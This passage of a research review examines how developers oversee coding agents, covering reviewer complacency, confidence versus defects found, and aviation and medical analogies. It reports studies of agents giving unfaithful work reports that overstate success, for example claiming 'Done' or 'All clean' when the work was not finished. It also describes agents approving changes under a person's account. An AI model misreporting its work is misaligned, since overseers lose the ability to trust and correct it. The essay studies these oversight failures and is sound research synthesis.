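If developers grow complacent, reviewers should approve a larger share of agent pull requests as they gain experience with agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in reviewers' first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth.

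The same projects approved 37.8% of human pull requests in January 2025 and 29.1% in June, so they did not become more lenient towards people. Agents' pull requests did not get smaller, so reviewers weren't just seeing easier changes.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers stop looking closely after many good experiences. They acknowledge that they did not measure code quality and that the agents were updated during the period. Better agent code would produce the same pattern, because it would deserve more approvals and fewer comments without affecting approval of human code.

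The researchers' main argument against this is that reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. They say reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected as deeply as before. That doesn't follow, because a reviewer with good reason to expect fewer errors also has good reason to spend less time looking for them, as the earlier arithmetic on when a review is worth doing shows. An approval also probably needs fewer comments than a request for changes, so reviewers who approved more would tend to comment less even if they read as carefully as ever.

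To tell complacency from well-founded trust, researchers would need to know how many faults the approved changes contained. If approvals rose while the share of faulty changes that reviewers let through stayed level, the reviewers' trust would look justified.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers checked the AI code more closely, that it had more wrong with it, or that the agent misunderstood what reviewers wanted.

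Agarwal and colleagues found that fewer agent changes were going unreviewed, which is compatible with reviewers becoming less careful, as Yu and colleagues' results suggest. Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues measured what regular reviewers did with the changes they reviewed. Projects could be reviewing more of their agents' work but looking at each change less closely.

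### What silence and speed can't show

A missing comment is weak evidence that nobody read the code. Suppose a reviewer reads half of the pull requests they approve. They comment on 40% of the ones they read and 5% of the ones they don't, perhaps with a quick "looks good". Out of 200 approvals, they leave no comment on 60 pull requests they read and 95 they didn't. With these invented numbers, the reviewer read 39% of the pull requests they approved without comment, compared with 50% of all the ones they approved.

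Elapsed time is no better a guide to whether developers checked the code. In Yu and colleagues' data, the typical wait between opening a pull request and a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while comments became rarer. The pull requests presumably spent most of that time in a queue. A fast merge is just as ambiguous, since the developer may have read the code before opening the pull request.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a case where researchers can see both the GitHub record and much of what lay behind it. Manji is the technical lead of a three-person engineering team at Bashi AI, a London company that makes software for credit funds. The company was preparing for an audit of its controls and wanted to show that every change had approval from someone other than its author.

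On 14 October 2026, one of Manji's agents merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds. An engineer had approved all seven in the preceding minutes, each with a written review of at least 459 characters. Anyone who saw only the merge times would wrongly assume that nobody had looked. The agent merged the pull requests into a working branch, a side copy of the code, and the engineer also approved the combined change before it reached the main code.

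A merge that looked careless had followed a review, but the written reviews, though they look thorough, may have rested largely on AI agents' reading. The engineer approved eight pull requests in ten minutes, and one of the company's two reviewing engineers said that AI agents read the changes and draft such reviews, while a person checks the agents' findings.

Approvals were just as hard to interpret. Between 3 and 16 October, the company merged 263 changes into its main code, excluding routine bot updates, and GitHub showed a valid approval for every one. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account, but GitHub recorded it as an ordinary approval by Manji.

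Manji had personally decided on some of those 71 changes and had an agent pass on the decisions, and had left others to agents instructed to look for faults. Manji kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now count how many there were of each. An engineer had approved each of the other 192 changes, but at least one engineer also used reviewing agents, so approval doesn't necessarily mean that a person read the code.

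The two engineers reported checking less thoroughly than their approvals might suggest. Asked whether they read and understood every changed line of the agents' pull requests, one chose 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the other chose 4. The first explained, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." A manager would have learned more about how closely they read by asking them than by counting their approvals.

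Both engineers said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or extreme values. One of them ran an agent's test five times and it failed three times, although GitHub's automated run had passed. The same engineer approved two other changes on the condition that someone first fix a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded both as ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged both changes without the fix.

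## Experiments that compare developers' confidence with the defects they find, 2022 to 2026

Researchers who plant faults in code know how many there are, whereas nobody knows how many were in the changes that Bashi AI accepted. The researchers can also ask reviewers how sure they are that the code is right.

### Confidence about security

An early experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks. The 33 who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code than the other 14 on four of the five tasks, but on average rated their answers as more secure on all five. With the tasks combined, the difference in actual security fell just short of statistical significance.

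Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, made a similar comparison with 44 professional developers, who each did one task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. The developers knew the researchers would judge security. None of the solutions the researchers could assess was fully secure, with or without Copilot, but most developers believed they had solved the task securely. Developers disagreed that they had done so after 3 of the 44 tasks done with Copilot and 8 of the 44 done without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

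Developers therefore overrated their code even without AI, and this experiment doesn't confirm that an assistant makes the problem worse. The standard was also demanding. For example, none of the programs that opened an encrypted connection checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name. A developer who has never heard of that check won't notice it is missing, and can sincerely report that the code is secure.

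Worrying about security doesn't reliably lead developers to look for problems. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), most of 14 developers said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code. None of them mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two caught unstated security problems without a reminder. The number who caught problems is better evidence of how closely they monitored the AI, because a developer can leave security out of a prompt and still check the code.

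In real projects, an automated scanner flagged vulnerabilities in vibe-coded changes at about 3.8 times the rate for code that people wrote alone, according to *SWE-chat* (2026). Some of that difference may arise because people vibe-code different kinds of software from the kinds they write alone.

### Defects that pass the tests

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, 36 participants who knew at least basic Python each produced six functions with a coding agent that edited the file directly. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two, and visibly failed the supplied tests in the other two, where a comment also pointed out the problem.

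Participants' code had to pass the supplied tests before they could submit it. The researchers warned them at the start that these tests covered only basic functions, and that code could pass them and still break a requirement. Participants who stopped checking once their code passed were therefore ignoring this warning.

One silent-defect task had no usable result, which left 71. The researchers worked out how far participants got on each task, using their messages to the agent, the tests they wrote and a log of their actions. The billing task, in which the agent's code ignored refunds, shows what each stage required.

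| Stage | Tasks that reached it | Example from the billing task |
|---|---|---|
| Some check beyond the required tests | 65 | Rerunning the supplied example |
| A check aimed at the task's own risks | 40 | Trying a cancelled charge |
| Evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | Entering a charge and an equal refund |
| Recognising the defect | 30 | Seeing that the balance should be zero |
| Fixing it | 26 | Subtracting the refund |

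Participants fixed two more defects outside this sequence, by inspecting and editing the code, which brought the total to 28 (39%).

The developers made at least one extra check in 92% of the tasks, so most of the failures weren't due to skipping checks altogether. Of the 43 defects they failed to fix, they made no extra check for six. For 23, they made only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its work. For five, they tested a real risk but the wrong one. For another five, the evidence was on the screen but they didn't understand it, much like the students in the life-support simulation who opened the right readings but didn't take them in. For the last four, they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

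Choosing what to test was the hardest part. Of the 65 tasks with an extra check, only 40 included one aimed at the task's own risks. Once participants had run such a check, they got through each of the three later stages about 87% of the time. One participant who succeeded had noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the code ignored capitalization, which the task required, and tested it.

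Some participants had the agent write the tests. This can work, but if the agent misunderstood a requirement, its tests may well repeat the mistake.

The counts for each stage are approximate. A second researcher coded about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first researcher 75% of the time. The method also can't detect silent reasoning. If a participant read the refund code, wondered about it and wrongly decided it was fine, they would appear to have made no relevant check.

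### Confidence and thoroughness

In 79% of the tasks where participants failed to fix the defect, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. When they had fixed the defect, their average confidence was only 0.18 points higher in the first round and 0.28 points higher in the second. Their confidence also had little relation to how hard a defect was to find.

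| What the agent's code did wrong | Fixed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Merged two classes when one started just as the other ended | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Dropped members who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Kept a machine's first status reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Kept the first waiting-list request it met instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
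| Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

If participants ended up with correct code on every task without a silent defect, their code was right on 171 of 214 tasks, or 80%, and it was reasonable for them to feel fairly sure each time. But their confidence barely fell on the tasks where they were wrong, so neither they nor a manager could have used it to decide which code needed another look.

Self-rated thoroughness was more informative. Participants rated themselves higher on tasks where they had spent longer than they usually did and had run the code more often. The average rating was 4.14 on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 3.49 on tasks where they missed it.

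The pattern also held within individuals. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Ten rated the fixed task higher, four rated both tasks the same and one rated the missed task higher. The paper doesn't account for the sixteenth. These participants evidently had some idea of when they had checked well.

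Hindsight may explain part of this, because participants gave the ratings after the task, and someone who has just found a bug has reason to feel thorough. Repairing a bug also takes time and involves running the code, so the link between ratings and effort may partly reflect repairs. But that link appeared across all the tasks, including those where the agent's code was correct, so hindsight probably isn't the whole explanation. The link was fairly weak, with differences in time accounting for only about 7% of the variation in a person's ratings.

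The ratings were not useful for comparing participants. Those who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not spend significantly longer or run the code significantly more often than those who gave lower ratings. People may use the rating scale differently. A manager would learn little from ranking developers by how thorough they say they are, but a developer who says "I checked this one less carefully than usual" is probably worth listening to.

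People can overestimate or underestimate their own effort. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, had 20 students press a button whenever a small motor on their shoulder or arm vibrated while they read code. The students reacted 11.2% more slowly when they had AI help, a sign of greater mental load, but they did not rate the work as more demanding.

### Skill, feedback and visible failures

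Better programmers fixed more of the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the figures for those two groups each rest on about a dozen tasks. Less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so using agents regularly apparently hadn't taught people how to check them.

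Between the two rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. They made extra checks on 92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, so a count of checks would have shown no improvement.

Participants improved most clearly at recognising defects. When they had produced evidence that revealed a defect, they understood it in 11 of 15 tasks in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. After the researchers allowed for differences between tasks, the increases in recognition and repair were statistically significant, but the increases in relevant checks and revealing evidence were not.

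It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the feedback and how much from practice, because every participant received feedback. One participant said that failing a task had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". People who suspect a trap in an experiment may be less suspicious of an agent they use at work.

Participants' average confidence on silent-defect tasks hardly changed between rounds, from 4.17 to 4.09. It was somewhat better justified in the second round because they fixed more defects, but it was still 3.94 on the defects they missed.

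A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The researchers describe this evidence as suggestive, because the second group had only six people.

The tasks that came before the visible failure in each round give more reason for caution. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects in those tasks. If the failure had made them more careful and the effect had then worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, but it was 9% for the defects that came last in each round. If the true rate were 39%, a result that low would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, so something else, such as tiredness late in the round, may have lowered it. The rise from 39% to 50% straight after a failure is also small, at about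 three extra defects out of 24.

The paper's overall figures also imply one more repair after a visible failure than these two counts include. In a group of 11 tasks, one repair changes the repair rate by nine percentage points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how long a warning's effect lasts. It doesn't disprove the first-failure effect in the life-support simulation, where one early failure still seemed to help after twenty correct diagnoses.

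The tasks were short, and one participant admitted putting in less effort because the work felt "low stakes". Professional developers might check important work more closely, but they would also have much more code to read and no experimenter to tell them that the tests were incomplete.

### Judging AI-written assertions

Some researchers hope to make reviewing easier by having developers review assertions written by an AI system instead of the whole program. Assertions are lines of code that check whether a function's result meets a condition and raise an error if it doesn't. This approach helps only if developers can tell correct assertions from incorrect ones.

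*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals, judged whether assertions were correct. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether the assertion was correct or incorrect and whether or not they had judged it accurately.

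These programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, but they also tended to accept assertions. If they had flipped coins, they would have rejected about the same share of the incorrect assertions (49%) but accepted only half of the correct ones.

Suppose that 10% of a system's assertions are wrong, and that developers judge them as well as these programmers did. Out of 1,000 assertions, they would accept 51 of the 100 wrong ones and about 665 of the 900 right ones. They could truthfully say that they had reviewed all 716 accepted assertions, but about 7% of those would still be wrong, compared with 10% before the review. That is a modest improvement for the effort, and the developers would also have rejected about 235 right assertions while catching 49 wrong ones.

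Programmers took an average of 123 seconds when they caught a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. Explanations in plain English did not help overall. Explanations that left out part of what the assertion required made programmers less accurate than complete explanations did. These incomplete explanations also raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation. A reviewer who reads a fluent but incomplete summary may therefore become more confident in the code without judging it any better.

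Experience did not predict accuracy in this study, whereas skill did help people find silent defects. The difference may be due to the tasks, since a skilled programmer working with an agent can run the code and try awkward inputs, while someone judging an assertion in a survey mostly has to reason about it. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models, so current models' errors may be easier or harder to spot.

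### Attention checks and eye tracking

Researchers can also plant errors while someone is still writing code. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 first-year students a tool that suggested one line at a time and occasionally suggested a deliberately wrong one, such as a line that counted down when the program needed to count up. Each wrong line was an attention check, which students failed if they accepted the line without immediately changing it.

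Students who accepted more suggestions with the Tab key failed more of the checks, with a correlation of .73. Much of this correlation follows from how the two measures are defined, because a student who accepts everything also accepts the wrong lines. The time students spent on a suggestion before acting is a more independent measure. Those who spent longer tended to fail fewer checks, but the correlation was weaker, at −.26.

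Failing the checks was only weakly related to how well students did on the task (−.17). A student can accept a bad line, run the program, see the wrong answer and correct it. Students who ran their code more often also tended to fail more checks, and some may have relied on running it to find mistakes. An attention check measures care at one moment, so it misses later checking.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) compared what reviewers said with where they looked. The researchers tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners reviewing four short files. People had written all the code, but some participants saw certain passages labelled as AI-written, while others saw the same passages without the label.

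Many reviewers said they had examined the labelled code more thoroughly. They did look at it for longer, spending an extra 15 seconds (60%) on one 25-line passage, but the length of their eye movements did not change. Short eye movements usually accompany close, line-by-line reading, so the researchers concluded that reviewers had spent more time without being more thorough.

That conclusion is a little harsh on the reviewers. Someone who reads a passage twice will make jumps of the same length both times but has still checked it more than someone who reads it once, so the reviewers' account of their behaviour may have been roughly right. Some of the others may have understated the change. Of the 32, 20 said they approached all the code in the same way, but they tended to give the labelled passages some extra attention. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score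 whether anyone found them, so the study can't show whether the extra time helped.

### Whether developers know what they don't understand

Developers may not learn how a function works when they ask an AI to write it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers write one function themselves and produce another with an AI chat assistant. The researchers then planted small faults in both functions and, without having warned participants, asked them to find the faults. On average, participants found 11% more of the faults in the code they had written themselves, and finished 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the assistant and engaged little with the task understood the code significantly less well.

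Developers who delegate may therefore be at a disadvantage when they review the code, even if they check it as carefully as they would their own. But they may be aware of this. In Balepur, Baumler and colleagues' *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 students built a small web game, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The agent's users did substantially worse on questions about their own code and reported understanding it less well, but they still preferred agents for their speed and ease of use.

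These students' reports about their understanding were correct in direction, while the confidence ratings in the silent-defect experiment mostly were not. However, the students were judging their own understanding, whereas the participants in the silent-defect experiment were judging whether the code met every requirement, which they may never have tested. A team deciding which of an agent's changes need a second reviewer might get more useful answers by asking developers whether they understand the code than by asking whether it meets every requirement.

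## Which aviation and medical findings carry over to coding agents

Research on pilots and clinicians leads to at least eight predictions about developers who supervise coding agents. In the table below, "supported" means a study of developers found the predicted pattern. "Untested" means we have found no study that looked for the pattern in a way that could have shown it was absent.

| Prediction | Precedent | Evidence from developers | Verdict |
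|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence survives missed errors | Doctors missed two-thirds of faulty AI drafts, yet 75% called the drafts safe | Dissanayake and colleagues recorded confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of 43 unfixed defects | Supported |
| Reliable output reduces checking | People missed a lone failure more often late in a session than early | Yu and colleagues saw approvals of agents' code rise and comments fall | Weakly supported |
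| Competing tasks worsen checking | People caught nearly all gauge failures when they had nothing else to do | No study has varied developers' other work and counted missed faults | Untested |
| A failure briefly revives checking | Students who had seen an aid fail accepted its next error less often | Participants fixed 12 of 24 defects straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 after a correct task in between | Weakly supported |
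| Experience gives no immunity | Wrong AI advice cut experienced radiologists' accuracy from 82% to 46% | Experience with agents made no detectable difference to defects fixed | Supported |
| A second checker adds less than expected | Pairs of nurses found 78% of planted errors, when independent lapses would give 89% | Studies count reviews, not the faults that each reviewer finds | Untested |
| Felt accountability helps | Pilots who felt accountable double-checked more, as Mosier and colleagues found | No study has measured it against the faults developers catch | Untested |
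| People recall checks they did not make | 67% of pilots recalled a sign of fire that the simulator never displayed | No study has compared a developer's memory of a check with a recording | Untested |

No developer study clearly contradicts any of these predictions, but half of them have yet to face a test they could fail.

Even in the laboratory, it was unclear whether people check less after a run of good results. The students in Manzey and colleagues' study kept opening nearly all the necessary readings through 18 correct diagnoses. Some people do notice that they check less. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." But neither that remark nor the rise in approvals shows whether people are complacent or have good reason to trust the AI.

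In aviation and medicine, people check automation better after it fails. The evidence on developers is consistent with this, but the result is too small to show how long the improvement lasts.

Programming skill helped developers find silent defects, so the stronger prediction that experience makes no difference at all is probably wrong. Experience with AI tools seems to help less. *From Preventive to Reactive* grouped developers by whether they started work before, during or after the spread of those tools, and the two who caught unstated security problems came from different groups. No participant had more than five years' experience, though, so the study can't show how a developer with 20 years' experience would do.

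That study also compared what participants said with what they did. Several said in interviews that they treated the AI as a junior colleague whose work they had to check. In the coding task that followed, these participants did not consistently prompt the AI with security in mind.

### The untested predictions

Developers now often run several agents at once. This resembles the laboratory task in which people neglected the gauges because they had other work. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes 14 developers who regularly work this way. They didn't always notice when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and they lost track of which session was working on which feature. A stalled agent wastes time but doesn't put a fault in the code, so this is only indirect evidence that developers running several agents miss more errors.

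In software, the second checker may be another agent. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a pilot with 20 pairs of agent turns, in which an agent from one company reviewed work by an agent from another. The reviews could raise serious issues, but the pilot did not measure whether the finished software improved. In testing, the system could also count a cancelled review as completed, which leaves much the same record as a nurse who signs without looking. Two agents may also miss the same errors, in which case the second would catch fewer of the remaining errors than its own success rate suggests.

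The nearest thing to evidence on accountability comes from Meta. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in late 2024 of a system that turned reviewers' comments into proposed patches. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see the patches, and the researchers concluded that reviewers felt responsible for checking them. Having more code on the screen could also explain the extra time. Meta didn't want slower reviews, so it next tried a version that kept the patch collapsed when the reviewer opened the change.

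It can also be unclear who is responsible for an agent's change. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), it may be the person who prompted the agent, the person who submitted the change, or the project's maintainer. If each assumes that another has read the code carefully, adding people won't help much.

No developer study found so far tests phantom memory directly. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) asked scientists who program to describe one remembered episode each. According to its limitations section, the answers show only what people remembered and chose to report, and may leave out some checks and exaggerate others. A larger study now under way, *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, won't settle the matter either, because Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) plan to build their theory from interviews with 20 to 50 professionals.

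Developers may also form false memories, because they see the same green "passed" message many times a week, much as a captain sets the same switch on hundreds of flights. A developer could easily remember last Tuesday's test run as today's. But the false memories in the cockpit concerned a rare emergency, and nobody knows whether routine checks produce them as often.

### How software work differs

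The predictions assume that supervising a coding agent is much like supervising an autopilot or a prescribing system. The next table lists nine differences, with a guess at how each would change what developers say they check, what a log or observer would record them checking, and which errors they catch.

| Difference | Stated checking | Observed checking | Effective checking | Evidence from developers |
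|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code stays available | Easier to verify | Less at approval, perhaps more later | Better, if someone goes back | Almost none |
| Tests do part of the work | More claims, based on passing tests | More test runs, less reading | Better for whatever the tests cover | Some |
| Many errors are reversible | Fewer claims, if people are candid | Less | Lower, often reasonably | Self-reports |
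| Developers choose what to delegate | More varied | Less on delegated work | Could go either way | Mixed |
| Review requires comprehension | More sincere mistakes | Longer reading | Lower | Some |
| More output per approval | Little change | Less per line | Lower | Self-reports |
| No licences or check flights | Higher, since few people verify it | Probably less | Lower | None |
| The agent writes the tests | More claims | More test runs | Lower than it appears | Little |
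| The agent reports on its own work | More second-hand claims | Less | Lower when the report is wrong | On the reports, not their effect |

### Differences that weaken the analogy

In the simulated flying task that Skitka gave to students, a gauge that strayed into the red returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded, so a student who missed it could not go back and check. Code remains available, so the developer or a colleague can still find a fault in a carelessly approved change later. This should also make claims about checking easier to verify, because a manager can ask a developer to explain a change they say they have read. But how often developers return to code they approved without reading is unknown.

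Tests are a bigger advantage because they can try many more cases than a person would and can run again after every change. But developers may trust them too much. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) and found that some treated test results as a guarantee of correctness when agent code was hard to review. These developers can truthfully report that they checked the code, and a log will show the check, but it misses silent defects, which by definition pass the tests.

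This habit may not be widespread. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 38% of developers said they relied on automated tests when reviewing agents' code, while 63% said they compared the output with the requirements. Comparing output with requirements is the check most likely to expose a silent defect, although the survey can't show how well developers did it.

Many mistakes in software are also cheap to undo, which changes the arithmetic of whether to check. In the earlier example, 4% of changes contained an error, a ten-minute review caught 60% of errors, and a missed error cost ten hours. The review saved 14.4 minutes on average. If the developer can reverse a bad change in one hour, the saving falls to

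0.04 × 0.6 × 60 = 1.44 minutes

and skipping the review is the better choice. A low rate of checking would then be no sign of complacency. Developers seem to see the value of this. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make people give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions were bounded, observable or reversible.

But reversibility can't explain all the light checking. Restoring old code doesn't recover a leaked password, and after six months other code may depend on the faulty part. If developers were adjusting their care to the stakes, those who work on safety-critical systems should approve an agent's actions without close review less often than other developers. In the same survey, they reported doing so more often for six of the seven types of action.

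Developers can also choose to work without an agent, and about half of the respondents (51%) did so when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. If people delegated only what they could easily check, they should catch more of the agent's errors. There are signs that respondents delegate selectively, since fewer gave agents high autonomy for security and compliance (39%) than for testing (53%). But the type of activity accounted for only about 2% of the variation in autonomy, compared with 28% for differences between developers. Some people evidently delegate freely whatever the task, and Huang and colleagues' observations suggest that developers may read least closely when the work is unfamiliar.

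The last difference, which may matter most, is that checking code means understanding it, whereas checking a gauge usually means comparing a reading with a known limit. Kaufman and Murali give the example of a function that should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a chosen threshold. An AI-written assertion for it skips pairs of equal numbers, when it should only avoid comparing a number with itself. If the list's only close pair is two 3s, the assertion raises an error even though the function correctly answers "yes". It also tests nothing when the function answers "no".

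A programmer could read that line several times with full attention and still think it was right. Ten developers who thought aloud while judging such assertions often matched each clause against the function's written description. This helps explain why they overlooked some faults, since a clause can match the right phrase and still have the wrong logic.

A developer who misses a fault may therefore not have been relying on the agent at all. They may have looked hard at the code and failed to understand it, in which case the obvious advice from cockpit research, to look more often, would help little. Some pilots also looked without understanding. When their aircraft failed to descend, they had checked the mode display but apparently hadn't grasped what it implied. Aviation Today also suggested that pilots who follow a faulty computer may doubt themselves more than they trust the machine,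 because they haven't been following events closely and assume they have fallen behind. Someone reading 800 lines of unfamiliar code has even more reason to think their confusion is their own fault.

### Differences that may make matters worse

A single approval can cover a lot of code. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents' solutions to a standard set of programming problems were consistently longer than the reference solutions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents' output, and 55% found large or multi-file changes hard to review.

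Suppose each file an agent changes has an independent 2% chance of containing a fault. A one-file change is then faulty 2% of the time, while a 20-file change contains at least one fault about 33% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰). The developer clicks "approve" once for either change and may say "I reviewed it" about both. The larger change needs much more checking, but the approval record wouldn't show whether the developer did it. The 2% rate is invented, and no developer study seems to have measured how the share of faults caught falls as a change grows.

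Airline pilots need a licence and regularly fly with an examiner watching, so a pilot who skips a check may hear about it on the next check flight. Most developers have no similar requirements, and may never learn that their approvals were careless if no harm results. Only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents reported logging or auditing their agents' actions, so many teams may have few records to check a developer's claims against.

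Licensing does not eliminate deviations, however. Berman recorded an average of 15 per flight among licensed crews who knew he was in the cockpit. No study has compared developers whose checking is examined with developers whose checking is not.

Wang and colleagues argue that when an agent writes both a program and its tests, the tests are no longer an independent check, because the developer must work out whether they reflect what the user wanted. Such tests can still catch crashes and slips, but they can miss a misunderstanding of what the user wanted, and the developer sees more passing tests than before. This could affect a lot of work, since Wu and colleagues' respondents gave agents high autonomy more often for testing than for any other activity. Their survey didn't measure how many faults got through as a result.

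### Agents that describe their own work

A coding agent usually writes a summary of its work, and a busy developer may read the summary instead of the code. An autopilot displays its mode but doesn't write a summary.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared agents' reports of their work with logs of that work. They sampled one report per session from real sessions in public projects and assessed 435 reports. In 162 (37.24%), at least one claim was "unfaithful", meaning that the agent's own records contradicted it or did not fully support it. Of these, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more.

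Most individual claims were sound. The researchers tested a detector on 2,356 claims, and its accuracy figures imply that about 480 of them, or a fifth, were unfaithful. Some of those may still have been true, because an agent that says "this works" without testing the code makes an unsupported claim even if the code works.

To find out what kinds of mistake agents make, Yang and colleagues examined 339 other claims that agents had conceded or corrected after a user challenged them. In 235 of them (69.3%), the agent had overstated its success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to the wrong branch, so the pull request the user cared about was unchanged.

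Another agent ran a program that checks code for faults and filtered the output down to the line with the totals, which were 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent then reported "All clean", but that line showed only that the check had run, and a later run found a formatting error. A developer who read the report and told a colleague that the check had found nothing would be sincere but wrong. This differs from phantom memory, because the developer would be repeating a false statement that they really had read in the agent's report.

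So an agent's report could lead developers to claim more checking while doing less themselves. We don't know how often this happens, because Yang and colleagues studied the reports but did not measure how many users believed them. Developers do notice some of these problems, and in Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Frequent false claims might even make people more watchful, as failures seemed to do in the laboratory.

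Once a user challenged a claim, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.29 more user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.57 minutes, so a few long disputes pulled up the averages. The times exclude the user's reading and thinking between messages.

The 37% comes from developers who chose to log their sessions, mostly early adopters working in public, and the researchers don't present it as a rate for coding agents in general. They also built a detector that used an AI model to compare each claim with the log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found only 60% when they just asked it to look for unfaithful claims. Misleading reports may be easier to fix than misunderstood code, because the evidence against them is usually already in the log.

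### How far to trust the analogy

The best reason to apply the cockpit and hospital research to developers is that they fail in some of the same odd ways. In the life-support simulation, the prescribing study and Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, some people had evidence of an error on their screens and still missed it. They seem to share a difficulty in noticing when something that is usually right is wrong, since people who were merely skipping checks wouldn't behave like this.

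The pattern also appears among non-experts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, and describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable view of AI.

Coding agents may not be the cause of the poor checking. Skitka could attribute missed events to the automation because students without an aid missed almost none of the same events. Most experiments with coding agents have no comparison group working without one, so a missed defect may just be hard to find. Mousavi and colleagues found that developers overrated the security of their code with or without Copilot. In public projects, human-written pull requests get about as little visible review as agent-written ones.

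However, developers who know that a machine wrote the code may be more suspicious of it than pilots are of a cockpit display. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed review conversations and found the extra rounds of discussion for AI-written code mentioned earlier. In an eye-tracking experiment, reviewers looked longer at passages labelled as AI-written. *Plausible Is Not Enough* also cites a study in which telling developers that code came from a language model increased some kinds of checking and improved performance.

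*The End of Code Review* (2026) raises a more radical objection, that the human monitor is becoming unnecessary. It argues that agents can now do everything code review is for, including finding defects and spreading knowledge through a team, and that having people review agents' work is an unstable halfway stage. If so, research on inattentive supervisors will soon be irrelevant to coding agents.

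The argument is plausible for routine changes, but the paper synthesises existing evidence and reports no new experiment. In the review conversations, projects adopted only 16.6% of the agents' suggestions, a significantly lower share than of people's. More than 95% of the agents' comments concerned defects or code improvements, while people also asked about understanding and testing, and shared knowledge. Agents have improved quickly, so the adoption rate may be out of date. But someone still has to decide when to believe the verifying agents, and that person will be supervising a system that is nearly always right.

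The sceptic is probably right that we don't know how much poor checking is due to agents. This matters less when a team wants to know whether its reviews work, because a review that misses a fault has failed, whatever the reason. The cause matters more when the team chooses a remedy. If developers miss faults because they rely on the agent, planting a few errors for them to find might help. If they can't understand the code, smaller changes or a reviewer who knows that part of the program would probably help more.

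### Why the percentages don't transfer

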